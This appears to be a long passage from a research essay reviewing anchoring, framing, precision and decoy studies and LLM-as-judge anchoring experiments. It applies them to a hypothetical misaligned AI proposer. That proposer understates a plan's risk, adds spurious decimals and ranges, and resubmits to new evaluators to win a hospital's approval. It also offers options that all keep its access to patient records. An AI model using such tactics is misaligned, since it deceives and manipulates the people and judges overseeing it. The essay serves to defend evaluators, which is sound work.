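Plans also come with reasons, but a proposer may sometimes do better to state a figure without defending it. In one small experiment in the meta-analysis, first movers who gave no argument for their offer did much better than second movers (g = 1.28), while those who gave one had only a slight advantage (g = 0.26). Each comparison involved fewer than 25 participants, so this is weak evidence.

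## Are evaluators who judge without bargaining anchored as well?

A juror who decides how much money an injured patient should receive neither pays it nor keeps it, and she can't make a counteroffer. She therefore resembles the hospital's evaluator more than the buyer of a factory does. Judges who pass sentence and academics who review papers are in a similar position. But the juror has an advantage over the evaluator, because she usually also hears from someone who opposes the proposed figure.

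Trials also separate two questions that bargaining combines, because jurors decide first whether the defendant is liable and then how much to award. Researchers can therefore measure how a large demand affects the award and, separately, whether it makes the plaintiff more likely to lose.

### What a demand does to mock jurors

In *Time Is Money*, Campbell, Chao and Robertson (2017) showed 732 American adults a 40-minute video of a malpractice trial. A doctor had told a man with back pain to take over-the-counter medicine without ordering a scan, and the man was now permanently disabled. In one version, the plaintiff's lawyer asked for $5 million for pain and suffering. In another, he explained that the law didn't allow him to suggest an amount. Among jurors who found the doctor negligent, the average award was $1,887,500 with the demand and $473,489 without it. Jurors were about as likely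 to find negligence with the demand (50.8 per cent) as without it (51.1 per cent).

These results give a rough value for the anchoring weight, w. If jurors would award an average of $473,489 unprompted, the demand moved the average about 31 per cent of the way to $5 million, so w is about 0.31. But many awards clustered at $5 million and many others were far smaller, so some jurors seem to have adopted the lawyer's figure outright while others moved little. The median award rose from $225,000 to $1 million, which implies a weight of only 0.16.

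This variation could help a proposer. In the earlier model, an evaluator would put the plan's risk at 12 per cent, the approval threshold is 10 per cent, and the credibility limit is 6 points. If every evaluator gave the proposer's figure a weight of 0.31, the proposer would have to understate the risk by about 6.5 points, which is too much to be believed. If instead a third of evaluators adopted any believable figure and the rest ignored it, the average weight would be almost the same, but a third of them would approve the plan. A proposer that could resubmit the plan to a different evaluator each time would probably succeed within a few attempts.

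In an earlier experiment, published in 2016, Campbell and colleagues varied both the size of the demand and the defence's response. Mock jurors watched a shortened malpractice trial in which the plaintiff asked for either $250,000 or $5 million. The defence either ignored the demand, offered a counter-anchor by saying that any award should be only $50,000, or attacked the demand as outrageous and argued that the plaintiff's whole case was not credible. The researchers then combined each juror's decision with those of eleven others picked at random to simulate full juries.

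The $5 million demand greatly increased damages, but it also made jurors slightly less likely to find the defendant liable, which suggests that an extreme demand makes a plaintiff somewhat less credible. Even when the researchers counted every lost case as an award of zero, the plaintiff did far better on average by asking for $5 million.

None of the three defences worked well against the $5 million demand, but the choice between them mattered when the plaintiff asked for $250,000. Jurors did not take the counter-anchor as an admission of liability, although defence lawyers often avoid naming a figure for fear that they will. *Anchors Away* (Magnus, 2026), a paper for a defence lawyers' seminar, reports that the counter-anchor reduced awards by 43 per cent compared with ignoring the demand and by 76 per cent compared with attacking it. Taken at face value, those percentages mean that attacking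 the demand was worse than ignoring it. They probably reflect the $250,000 demand, since no defence did much against the $5 million one. The paper also lists two older studies of counter-anchors, one of which found that they reduced awards and the other that they had no effect.

A liability verdict is the closest thing in these experiments to approving a plan, and the plaintiff's demand barely affected it. But jurors had little reason to let the demand influence that verdict, since the amount a plaintiff wants isn't evidence of whether the doctor was negligent. The proposer's 2 per cent bears directly on the hospital's decision, so this result shouldn't reassure the hospital much.

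### How extreme a demand can be

Jurors in some experiments responded even to absurd demands. Campbell and colleagues describe a 1996 study in which Chapman and Bornstein tested requests from $100 to $1 billion, and awards moved towards the request at both ends of the range. The low end is more relevant to a proposer that understates risk.

Marti and Wissler (2000) found that larger requests raised awards only up to a point. According to Plaintiff Magazine's *The psychology of asking a jury for a damage award*, they had mock jurors consider requests of $1.5 million, $15 million and $25 million. Awards were lowest after the $1.5 million request and highest after the $15 million one. Jurors saw the $25 million request as overreaching, and their awards were in between. An overreaching plaintiff therefore lost only part of the benefit of a high anchor, a milder penalty than the model's credibility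 limit.

Campbell and colleagues say that their 2016 experiment casts doubt on this decline. The experiment is a weak test because it stopped at $5 million, well below the point at which Marti and Wissler's jurors objected. The two cases also involved different injuries, and $5 million for one injury may be as outrageous as $25 million for another.

In a study of actual juries, summarised by Campbell and colleagues, Shari Diamond and colleagues (2011) found that a high demand can backfire if jurors consider it "outrageous". They also found that jurors accepted 12.5 per cent of demands that the plaintiff had backed with specific evidence, but only 1.8 per cent of other demands. The study was observational, and plaintiffs with specific evidence may have had better cases. Still, the result suggests the opposite of the small bargaining experiment in which people did better by giving no argument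 for their offer.

*Time Is Money* offers some experimental support for giving reasons. In two of its four versions, the plaintiff's lawyer calculated that his client would spend 4,979,520 minutes in pain. Of the jurors who heard this, 59 per cent found negligence, compared with 51 per cent of those who did not. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the calculation may have helped to justify a large request. But the share finding negligence also rose, from 51 to 57 per cent, when the lawyer gave the minutes without requesting a sum, so there may be another explanation. The calculation did not significantly increase awards. A number close to five million strongly influenced awards when it was in dollars but had little or no effect when it was in minutes, so mentioning a large number is not enough to anchor a judgment.

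### Sentencing demands put to legal professionals

Judges seem to be anchored too, despite having training and experience that jurors lack. Mussweiler and colleagues describe an experiment in which judges considered a prosecution demand of either 34 or 12 months in prison for the same crime. Those who saw the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, even though the demand came from someone with no legal expertise. The demands were 22 months apart, so each extra month demanded added about a third of a month to the sentence, a weight of about 0.35.

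Englich, Mussweiler and Strack's *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006) tested whether a sentencing demand must carry information to influence legal professionals. In the first of its three studies, the demand came from an irrelevant source; in the second, the researchers told participants that it had been picked at random; in the third, participants produced it themselves by throwing dice. The legal professionals moved their sentences towards the demand in all three, and expertise did not reduce the effect. In a 2005 experiment, an obviously biased person shouted an extreme demand into the courtroom, and that influenced legal experts too.

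If these results are right, telling an evaluator that a figure is worthless won't stop it from influencing her. The dice result deserves the most caution, because *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found that random anchors had reduced effects or none. The experiment with demands of 34 and 12 months is easier to accept, because a judge may assume that any demand in a case file has some basis.

Many studies have replicated the general finding that higher demands bring higher awards. In the 1950s, the Chicago Jury Project played recordings of a trial to jurors on duty and found that awards rose with the demand. *Time Is Money* found the same about sixty years later with people recruited online. It also includes a version with 179 law students, but that version tested only the calculation of minutes, not the effect of the $5 million demand. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports that anchoring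 effects in general also remain large after correction for publication bias.

Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues pooled the experiments on legal decisions in a meta-analysis. In a passage quoted in Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences*, they conclude that a high demand gives a solid advantage as long as it isn't absurd, and that the effect is somewhat weaker in criminal cases than in civil ones. Counter-anchors help somewhat but don't substantially reduce the influence of the first figure. They also found that legal caps on damages act as anchors. An approval threshold might do the same. If the hospital tells its evaluator that the limit is 5 per cent, her estimates may move towards that figure before she reads the plan.

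### Reviewers who revise their own scores

The best evidence on the other side comes from academic peer review. Authors often complain that reviewers barely change their scores after reading a rebuttal. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) asked 108 computer scientists, most of them PhD students, to each review the same paper to test whether anchoring was the cause.

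The fake paper described software that flags untrustworthy products on shopping sites, and it presented its main result in an animated chart. Half of the participants saw the animation, in which the software raised a score from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The others saw only the first frame, where the score reached 2.23. Once this second group had submitted their reviews, the experimenter acted surprised that they had not seen an animation, secretly repaired the web page and asked them to reload it. They could then revise their scores. Because the fault appeared to be technical, reviewers had no reason to blame the paper's authors.

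If reviewers anchored on their first scores, their revised scores should have stayed below those of people who had seen the working chart all along. Liu and colleagues found no significant sign of this:

| Average score | First frame only | After revision | Working chart from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

"Evaluation" is the review form's category for how well the evidence supports the paper's conclusions. The chart should have affected this category most, and revised scores in it ended up slightly above those of the comparison group.

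But the trial was too small to show much about overall scores. Liu and colleagues had aimed to detect a difference of 0.25 points, but the scores varied more than they had expected. Given that variation, a standard calculation puts the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect at about 0.7 points. The frozen chart had initially lowered overall scores by only 0.52 points. Even complete anchoring, with no reviewer revising anything, could have gone undetected, because the final comparison would have been identical to the first one, which narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.058).

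The evaluation scores are more informative. Liu and colleagues measured the gap between groups by the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer from the comparison group gave a higher score than one from the experimental group, with ties split evenly. A value of 0.50 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.64 before revision and 0.49 afterwards (95 per cent confidence interval 0.38 to 0.59). Complete anchoring would have left it at 0.64, which is outside the interval. An anchoring weight of one third, similar to what the courtroom experiments imply, would have left it at about 0.55, which is inside. The trial therefore can't show that reviewers are less anchored than jurors.

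Other features of the trial could have hidden anchoring or prevented it. Some participants said they couldn't tell whether even the better result was impressive, and 28 of the 54 who saw the chart change altered none of their scores. Reviewers also revised in private, but at a real conference they might defend their first opinion in front of colleagues. The 13 least confident reviewers in the experimental group did end up about half a point below their counterparts overall, but confident reviewers showed no gap. The groups are very small, and Liu and colleagues treat this only as a lead for future work.

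A proposer's claim is more like someone else's opinion than like the evaluator's own earlier score. The evidence from peer review on whether other people's opinions anchor reviewers is mixed. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023), in *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, found no evidence that the first argument in a discussion has too much influence on the reviewers or the person chairing it. But Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues in which 47 per cent of reviewers changed their scores after seeing made-up scores attributed to other reviewers. Some of these changes may have been reasonable, since a colleague's score is normally evidence about a paper.

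### Is a risk estimate more like an award or a review score?

Anchoring may be stronger in courts than in peer review partly because money for pain has no natural scale. Jurors may agree that a man has suffered badly and still have no idea whether that means $200,000 or $2 million, so any figure helps. Prison sentences have only a slightly clearer scale. In an experiment that Campbell and colleagues describe, judges sentencing the same offender gave an average of 9.7 years when asked to answer in years, but 66.4 months, or about 5.5 years, when asked for months. A review form has only a handful of possible scores, each with a stated meaning. The weaker effect in criminal cases fits this explanation, though criminal and civil cases differ in many other ways.

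Estimating a plan's risk of failure falls somewhere between the juror's task and the reviewer's. The risk can't be below zero or above 100 per cent, and the evaluator can work through the eight steps of the migration one at a time. But few people have a feel for the difference between 4 and 8 per cent. An evaluator who reads the plan and then names one overall figure is probably closer to the juror. If the hospital gave her a form with written criteria for each step, she would be closer to the reviewer, and the proposer's figure would probably matter less, although none of these studies tested that.

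The source of the anchor differs too, but it is harder to say which source should have the stronger effect. People might stick to their own earlier score more than to a stranger's demand, because changing it means admitting a mistake. The broken chart removed that embarrassment, since the reviewers had correctly judged what they were shown. A plaintiff's or prosecutor's demand is openly partisan and so should be easy to discount, yet jurors and judges still moved towards it.

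Perhaps the most important difference is that the reviewers could see that their first score was out of date, because the working chart replaced the evidence behind it. Jurors never find out what the right award was. The hospital's evaluator is in the jurors' position unless someone gives her new evidence about the risk itself, such as the rehearsal log.

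## How do framing, precision and the list of options add to the pull of a figure?

A proposer that states a risk of 2 per cent also chooses how to word the statement, how many decimal places to give, what reasons to offer and which alternatives to list. Some of these choices may make the evaluator rely more on the figure, which raises the anchoring weight, w. Others change how much risk she will accept, or which plan looks sensible, without changing her estimate of the risk, so hiding the figure from her would not prevent their effects.

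### Gains, losses and requests

Framing means describing the same facts in different words. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem (1981), participants chose between two programmes for fighting an outbreak that was expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the certain option. The other group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain option.

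The Many Labs project (2014) repeated the problem in 36 samples and replicated the effect at roughly half its original size. Researchers still disagree somewhat about what the effect means. David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the two versions describe slightly different facts.

This is framing rather than anchoring, because nobody had to estimate anything and both groups had equivalent numbers. In the model, framing is closer to a change in the approval threshold, t, which could make it more powerful than a low figure. The riskiest plan that can pass has a risk of t + wc, so a frame that made the evaluator willing to accept 1 more point of risk would raise that limit by a full point, whatever the value of w.

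Any migration is a gamble compared with keeping the old database. If a plan describes keeping it as a certain loss of 400 bookings a year, the evaluator might accept a risk that she would have refused if the plan had described the bookings the old database still handles. She can check for this by rewriting the comparison in the opposite terms. If her preference changes, the wording was at least partly responsible for it.

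Wording can also affect how well an anchor works. In *Open to offers, but resisting requests* (2019), Majer, Trötschel, Galinsky and Loschelder compared opening proposals worded as offers ("I am offering my A for your B") with the same proposals worded as requests ("I am requesting your B for my A"). Across five experiments, people who opened with an offer gained the usual advantage from going first. Opening with a request removed the advantage and sometimes reversed it. Leuphana's *Verhandlungstaktik Angebote sind attraktiver als Forderungen* (2019), a university press release, explains that a request draws recipients' attention to what they would lose, so they resist concessions.

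A plan that gives the system access to patient records could request that access or offer a free migration in exchange for it. The evaluator's resistance to the request would be useful to the hospital, and framing the access as an exchange might remove that resistance. She could restore it by listing everything the hospital would give up under the plan before reading what it would get. But all five experiments come from one team and concern bargaining, where both sides expect to give something up.

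A proposer can also direct the evaluator's attention to the evaluator's own limit. Schaerer, Schweinsberg and colleagues (2019), in *Win-win in distributive negotiations*, asked 444 MBA students to imagine selling a flat with a target price of $520,000, a minimum of $380,000 and an offer of $450,000. Sellers who first wrote about their minimum made an average counteroffer of $510,092, compared with $521,283 for those given no such instruction and $534,880 for those who wrote about their target. The sellers who wrote about their minimum were also more satisfied with the same offer.

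Here the seller's minimum seems to have worked as an anchor and also made the offer look good by comparison. A proposer who describes a plan's risk as "well within your 5 per cent limit" encourages the same comparison. The evaluator might do better to ask what risk a good migration should carry. The researchers gave the instruction in this experiment, but Schaerer and colleagues report that the approach also works when the other negotiator asks the question. Its effect weakened, and could even reverse, depending on the recipient's power.

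### Exact figures and ranges

A figure of 2.3 per cent looks more carefully worked out than one of 2 per cent. *Precise offers are potent anchors* (Mason, Lee and colleagues, 2013) tested whether exact prices are also stronger anchors. In one study, 280 people imagined haggling over bracelets in Istanbul after a shopkeeper asked for $19, $20 or $21. Those who heard the round price countered $9.54 below it on average, while those who heard $19 or $21 countered $8.17 below the asking price, a gap 14 per cent smaller.

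In the model, an evaluator moves away from the stated figure by (1 − w) times the gap between that figure and her own estimate. If she moved 14 per cent less, a w of 0.4 would rise to about 0.49, and the highest risk a plan could carry and still pass would rise from 12.4 to 12.9 per cent. The gain is modest, but the proposer gives up nothing by adding a decimal place.

The evidence on final outcomes is weaker. Mason and colleagues also had pairs negotiate over a car, and told about half of the buyers who made the first offer to choose an exact figure. Final prices were closer to the opening offer when it was exact, but buyers with exact figures had also opened about $600 higher, so they started closer to a likely final price. They paid $12,932 on average, against $13,022 for buyers without that instruction, and the difference was not statistically significant.

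Experts can find a figure too exact. Loschelder, Friese and colleagues (2016), in *The too-much precision effect*, ran five experiments with 1,320 people. In one, 179 people in the car trade considered buying a year-old Peugeot. The mechanics knew cars but rarely negotiated sales, while the salespeople did so constantly. The table gives the average of the highest prices they would pay:

| Seller's opening price | Mechanics | Salespeople |
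|---|---|---|
| €28,000 | €21,875 | €22,447 |
| €27,830 or €28,170 | €23,285 | €23,931 |
| €27,837.63 or €28,162.37 | €23,586 | €20,929 |
| The same exact prices, with reasons | €24,222 | €23,350 |

The salespeople thought a seller who quoted cents was less competent. Most of this penalty disappeared when the seller explained that he had adjusted an expert's valuation for three things, such as a small scratch. In another experiment, recruiters reacted similarly to a job candidate who asked for €47,842.87, but the benefit of giving reasons fell just short of statistical significance.

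Precision seems to work mainly by making the proposer look well informed. In all five experiments, the effect was statistically accounted for by how competent people thought the other side was, and not by the rival explanation that exact numbers make people adjust in smaller steps. The effect of precision is therefore part anchoring and part ordinary trust. Petrowsky and colleagues likewise treat impressions of the person making an offer as a separate mechanism, because anchoring alone can't explain all the findings on first offers.

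An expert evaluator may not be suspicious of an AI proposer's decimals. Loschelder and colleagues expect the backlash against precise figures to depend on the expert having a human counterpart to judge and on round numbers being normal in the market. Software routinely produces long decimals, so 2.37 per cent in a migration plan would probably not look odd. A better test is whether the proposer's method could justify the precision. If a figure of 2.3 per cent came from counting failures in rehearsals, it would take more than 80,000 rehearsals to establish the rate to within a tenth of a percentage point.

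The basic precision effect has limits. Loschelder and colleagues note that all 49 studies published by March 2016 had found that more precise numbers were stronger anchors, but this uniformity may partly reflect failed studies that were never published. *Precision in a Seller's Market* reports that round asking prices can lead to higher counteroffers and selling prices. Lee, Loschelder and colleagues (2018), in *Too precise to pursue*, found that exact offers made people less willing to start negotiating, because the other side seemed inflexible. That reluctance would do little to protect the hospital, since its evaluator has to read the plan anyway.

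A range can also work as an anchor. In Columbia Business School's *To Anchor a Negotiation, Two Points May Be Better Than One* (2015), Daniel Ames and Malia Mason describe five studies of offers such as "$60,000 to $65,000" from a job candidate who would otherwise have asked for $60,000. Both ends of the range influenced what recipients thought the other side would settle for, although Ames and Mason had expected employers to hear only the lower number. These ranges led to better final prices than the single figure. Asking for one higher figure did not improve the price and led to nearly twice as many impasses.

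For a stated risk, lower is more ambitious, so the equivalent range is "1 to 2 per cent" where the plan would otherwise have said 2. The evaluator might even accept a low figure that they would not believe on its own, because the upper end of the range is believable, although Ames and Mason did not test this. They also found that recipients thought it rude to reply with a number far outside the range. That should matter less to an evaluator who doesn't have to make a counteroffer.

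An honest estimate of risk usually needs a range, so the hospital should look at what the upper end includes rather than treat the range itself as a warning sign. The earlier analysis gave anything from 2 to 15 per cent. Reporting that as "1 to 2 per cent" would be worse than reporting 2 per cent alone, because the range appears to admit uncertainty while leaving out every result above 2 per cent.

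### Reasons attached to a figure

Giving reasons for a figure can make it less persuasive. Maaravi, Ganzach and Pazy (2011), in *Negotiation as a Form of Persuasion*, had 202 people play the buyer of a flat. They read about its advantages and drawbacks, did a word puzzle, and then saw an asking price of $190,000. For half of them, the seller added that the building was renovated, had a lift and stood near a park, all of which the buyers already knew. The researchers also varied whether buyers could still see the description when they replied.

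| Average counteroffer | Price alone | Price with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Description still visible | $147,279 | $139,737 |
| Description no longer visible | $136,867 | $145,429 |

Buyers who could look up the drawbacks in the description wrote more counterarguments to the reasons and offered less than buyers who had to rely on memory. The difference in offers was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.052), but other studies in the paper found effects in the same direction.

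One of these, in which pairs negotiated over a factory by email, appears to be the small experiment mentioned earlier in which people did better by giving no argument. Its price results exclude the 13 of 56 pairs that didn't reach a deal. Pairs who gave reasons reached a deal more often (87 per cent against 70). That difference could be due to chance, but reaching a deal is closer than the price to what a proposer seeking approval wants.

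Reasons have an effect separate from anchoring, though they can weaken an anchor. In another of the studies, the seller named no price and asked the buyer to make an offer. Praise for the flat still lowered the average offer, from $141,289 to $134,346.

These results seem to conflict with those of Loschelder and colleagues, whose sellers benefited from giving reasons, but the sellers gave different kinds of reasons. Maaravi's sellers repeated known selling points or called the price fair, while Loschelder's explained how they had reached the number, which is what a suspicious expert is likely to ask. Maaravi and colleagues also found that calling a price fair backfired when the price was extreme and made no significant difference when it was moderate. A proposer that states a believable risk may therefore lose little by defending it.

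An evaluator should have the material for a rebuttal in front of her when she reads a rationale. For the hospital, that means the full list of steps, the rehearsal log and the record of past failures. The buyers read a description written by researchers, who made sure to include three drawbacks. An AI proposer writes its own description and can leave the drawbacks out, which makes counterarguments hard to find. The buyers also had a motive to argue because they wanted a lower price, whereas an evaluator who wants the migration to go ahead may not look for objections.

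### Choices the proposer arranges

A list of alternatives can favour one of them without misstating any figure. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) asked students to choose between two products, such as cars or beers, described by two attributes, for example price and quality. They then added a decoy, a third option that was clearly worse than one of the originals but not the other. Hardly anyone chose the decoy, but when it was included, the share choosing the option clearly better than it rose by about 9 percentage points on average.

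Suppose the hospital can choose a quick migration with a 9 per cent risk for £30,000 or a gradual one with a 4 per cent risk for £60,000. A third plan with an 11 per cent risk for £35,000 adds no useful option, because it is riskier and more expensive than the quick migration, but it may make the quick migration look like good value.

Replications of the decoy effect have had mixed results. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) found it when they described options in numbers, but it largely disappeared when people could see pictures of the options or experience them directly. Plans usually come as tables of numbers, so this limit does little to protect the hospital. The evaluator can counter the effect by crossing out any option that another one beats on every count and then comparing the rest.

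An option can also gain support by being in the middle. Simonson (1989) called this the compromise effect and suggested that a middle option is easier to justify. In Simonson and Tversky (1992), people split evenly between cameras costing $170 and $240. With a $470 model also on offer, 57 per cent chose the $240 camera and 22 per cent the $170 one. The effect has generally held up better than the decoy effect, though its size varies with the products and the study design.

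The compromise effect may be related to anchoring. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) argues that people stay close to an anchor partly because moving far from it feels extreme. In both cases, something the proposer supplies determines what counts as extreme. If a plan lists budgets of £50,000, £80,000 and £150,000, the £80,000 looks moderate only because of the £150,000. An evaluator who had written down her own figure of £50,000 before reading the plan would have a better idea of what a moderate budget was.

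Offering several options can help a proposer even when none of them is a bad one. *Multiple equivalent simultaneous offers (MESOs) reduce the negotiator dilemma* (Leonardelli, Gu and colleagues, 2019) compared opening with a single package against opening with several that the offerer valued equally. Over six experiments, offering a choice improved both the deal and the relationship. Monash Business School's article on the research, *The art of the deal*, explains that people can easily find a reason to dismiss one option but are more receptive when they have several. Recipients may also see the choice as a sign of sincerity.

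In ordinary bargaining, offering several equivalent options can benefit both sides, because the recipient's choice reveals what she cares about. *The Negotiator's Dilemma*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, recommends it for that reason. A misaligned proposer, however, would offer options that serve its own aims equally well. The hospital might receive three migration plans that differ in cost, speed and downtime but all give the system lasting access to patient records. The evaluator would have a real choice about everything except that access. She could spot this mild form of agenda control by asking what all the plans have in common and whether any plan could do without it.

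A proposer can also present its options one after another. Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked students to accompany a group of young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo, and 17 per cent agreed. They first asked other students to work as unpaid counsellors for two hours a week over at least two years. After these students refused, half agreed to the zoo trip. Genschow and colleagues repeated the study in 2021 and again found more agreement after the large request.

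Cialdini and colleagues concluded that people agreed mainly because they felt obliged to return a concession. A third group only heard the large request described before receiving the small one, and just 25 per cent of them agreed. This suggests that anchoring, which would make two hours look short beside two years, was not the main cause. In a second experiment, the advantage disappeared when a different person made the smaller request.

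None of these experiments tested whether a human evaluator feels that obligation towards an AI system, and she may not. If she does, having refused a larger plan last week could make this week's smaller request harder to turn down, even if the proposer never needed the larger one. A colleague who had not seen the first plan would not feel obliged to make a concession and could judge the second on its own.

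## Are language models pulled by the figures and offers they are shown?

The hospital could give the evaluator's job to a language model. Developers already use models to score other models' work and decide whether it passes. Several research groups have tested whether a number in the judging model's instructions changes its verdict. Others have let models bargain with each other and compared the opening offers with the final deals.

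### Judges that see an earlier score

In the largest of these tests, *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic and colleagues asked eight models to grade 20 fixed texts. GPT-5.2 had written five texts each for summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions, all meant to be competent but not exceptional. The models scored each text from 0 to 5, and 4 or more counted as a pass.

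Each judge graded every text under three conditions. In the first, it saw only the task, the text and the grading criteria. In the second, a note added that the text was a revision. In the third, the note also gave the number of the attempt and a score from an earlier evaluation. That score was a random number between 0 and 3.99, but the researchers did not tell the judges this. They repeated each evaluation 100 times at each of four settings for output randomness, for a total of 192,000 attempted evaluations.

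The table compares the third condition with the first:

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

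The fall in score was statistically significant for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B, but neither of the two increases in the share passed was. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 moved the most, so stronger models were not safer. Size made no consistent difference within the Llama family.

A small pull on the score could still change many verdicts. Gemma's average score fell by 0.07, but the share of texts it passed fell by almost 6 percentage points. Llama 3.2 3B's average score fell more, by 0.25, but its pass rate fell by 3 points. An anchor changes the verdict only on work close to the threshold, as in the earlier model of the hospital's evaluator.

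The drop in scores also depended on the kind of work, averaging 0.05 in code review and 0.28 to 0.34 in the other three categories. Judges can point to specific errors in code, which may explain the smaller drop, just as checkable errors may explain the apparent difference between peer reviewers and jurors. A migration plan is probably closer to code than to a short story, which is mildly encouraging for the hospital, but each category had only five texts and the judges varied a lot on code.

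Two features of the experiment limit how far it applies to a proposer seeking approval. Every earlier score was failing, so the experiment could test whether judges would mark good work down, but not whether they would approve bad work. The score also appeared to come from another judge, who had no stake in the result. A model might discount the same number if it came from the proposer, or trust it more because the proposer knows the plan best.

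A second, slightly more relevant experiment used 441 messages from a company's system for checking marketing, which people had labelled "compliant", "drifting" or prohibited. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.62 per cent of these when shown no earlier label, but only 11.26 per cent when shown the classifier's wrong one. Telling it that the message was up for revision, without showing a label, made almost no difference.

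The classifier had labelled the other 219 messages correctly, so the researchers made up a wrong label for each. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these messages correctly on its own, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of those (10.18 per cent). All 219 messages were drifting or prohibited, and the researchers picked at random between the two wrong labels, so about half of the made-up labels should have been "compliant". Some of the switches were therefore probably towards approval, although Kapetanovic and colleagues don't report how many went in each direction.

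### Does the size of the figure matter?

GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing an average score of 5.00 with no note, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with an earlier score. Changing that earlier score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference. Kapetanovic and colleagues call this a threshold-like response, because the model seems to react to the presence of a score and not to its size.

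If evaluators generally behave like this, the formula used so far is wrong, because under it a lower stated figure always produces a lower estimate, until the evaluator stops believing the figure. Suppose instead that any favourable figure lowers the evaluator's estimate by 2 points. A plan with a 12 per cent risk then passes a 10 per cent threshold whether the proposer states 2 per cent or 9 per cent.

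This would make a strategic anchor safer for the proposer to use. In the linear model, the proposer had to know the evaluator well to find a figure that was low enough and still believable. If the evaluator instead responds only to the presence of a figure, a moderate one works as well as an extreme one, so the credibility limit hardly matters and an auditor who looks for implausibly low figures finds none. Adding a few points to the proposer's figure before weighing it wouldn't help the evaluator either, since her estimate doesn't depend on how low the figure is. But the proposer could not get a much riskier plan approved by exaggerating more.

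Every earlier score was below the pass mark, so a simpler reading of the result is that a judge took both 1.0 and 3.9 to mean that somebody had already rejected the text. On that reading, a proposer's figure would matter mainly for whether it was above or below the pass mark. The note with the score also gave an attempt number, so the score may not have caused the whole drop.

The evidence that models respond to the mere presence of an earlier score, whatever its size, is weak. Kapetanovic and colleagues chose this text because the effect on it was large. Of three Llama models they tested in the same way, only the smallest showed a similar pattern, and it was much weaker. On a summary used for another test, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point in the earlier score, close to the weight of about a third found in jurors and judges. With a weight of 0.27, the linear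 formula predicts an average fall of 0.47 points on the summary, and the actual fall was 0.43. The size of the earlier score therefore seems to have affected GPT-4.1's score on the summary but not on the text chosen for its large effect.

### Reasoning and warnings

The test on the summary compared the ordinary instructions with two possible safeguards: telling GPT-4.1 to work through each criterion separately before scoring, and telling it to disregard earlier scores and attempt numbers.

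| Added instruction | Score without the note | Score with the note | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Reason step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Disregard earlier scores | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Neither safeguard reduced the fall, and reasoning made it larger. With the warning, GPT-4.1's scores no longer depended on how low the earlier score was, but they still dropped by nearly half a point when there was an earlier score. A test that compared only high anchors with low ones would have made the warning appear to work.

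The warning did better on the compliance labels. With it, accuracy on the 219 messages was 74.43 per cent whether or not GPT-4.1 saw a wrong label, and only 7 of 163 correct judgments switched to the wrong label. With step-by-step reasoning, 20 of 149 switched, which is not clearly better than with the ordinary instructions. On the messages that the old classifier had got wrong, each safeguard doubled the share that GPT-4.1 corrected despite seeing the wrong label, to 22.5 per cent. It still corrected more when it saw no label (30 per cent with the warning and 37 per cent with reasoning). Leaving out the earlier verdict avoids the problem when the workflow allows it.

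Longer reasoning doesn't seem to help much elsewhere. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) let seven models reason at increasing length, and no amount of reasoning reduced anchoring. Anchoring was the only bias in the study that ran in the same direction in the models as in people. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced the effect slightly on all five anchoring questions, but the reduction was just short of statistical significance.

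Researchers disagree about whether better models are anchored less. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites work by Huang and colleagues and by Takenami and colleagues that found less anchoring in reasoning models. It also cites Lou and Sun, who found that stronger GPT models stayed anchored even when told to ignore the number. Some of the disagreement may come from the questions used, because a model that can already answer correctly doesn't need to rely on the number it is shown.

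### What the model already knows

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gives the clearest example, measuring anchoring with an index on which 0 means the model ignored the number and 1 means its answer moved as far as the number did, much like w. On general-knowledge questions, the median index was exactly 0. On questions about invented quantities, which no model could have learned, it was between 0.90 and 1.01. Naming the anchoring effect in the prompt did not lower the index.

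Returning the anchor for an invented quantity isn't necessarily a mistake, since the anchor is the only information the model has. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* suggests that models don't rely partly on the anchor, as people do when they know a little about a subject. But GPT-4.1's weight of 0.27 on the summary looks like partial reliance, perhaps because a judge with a text to read always has some information.

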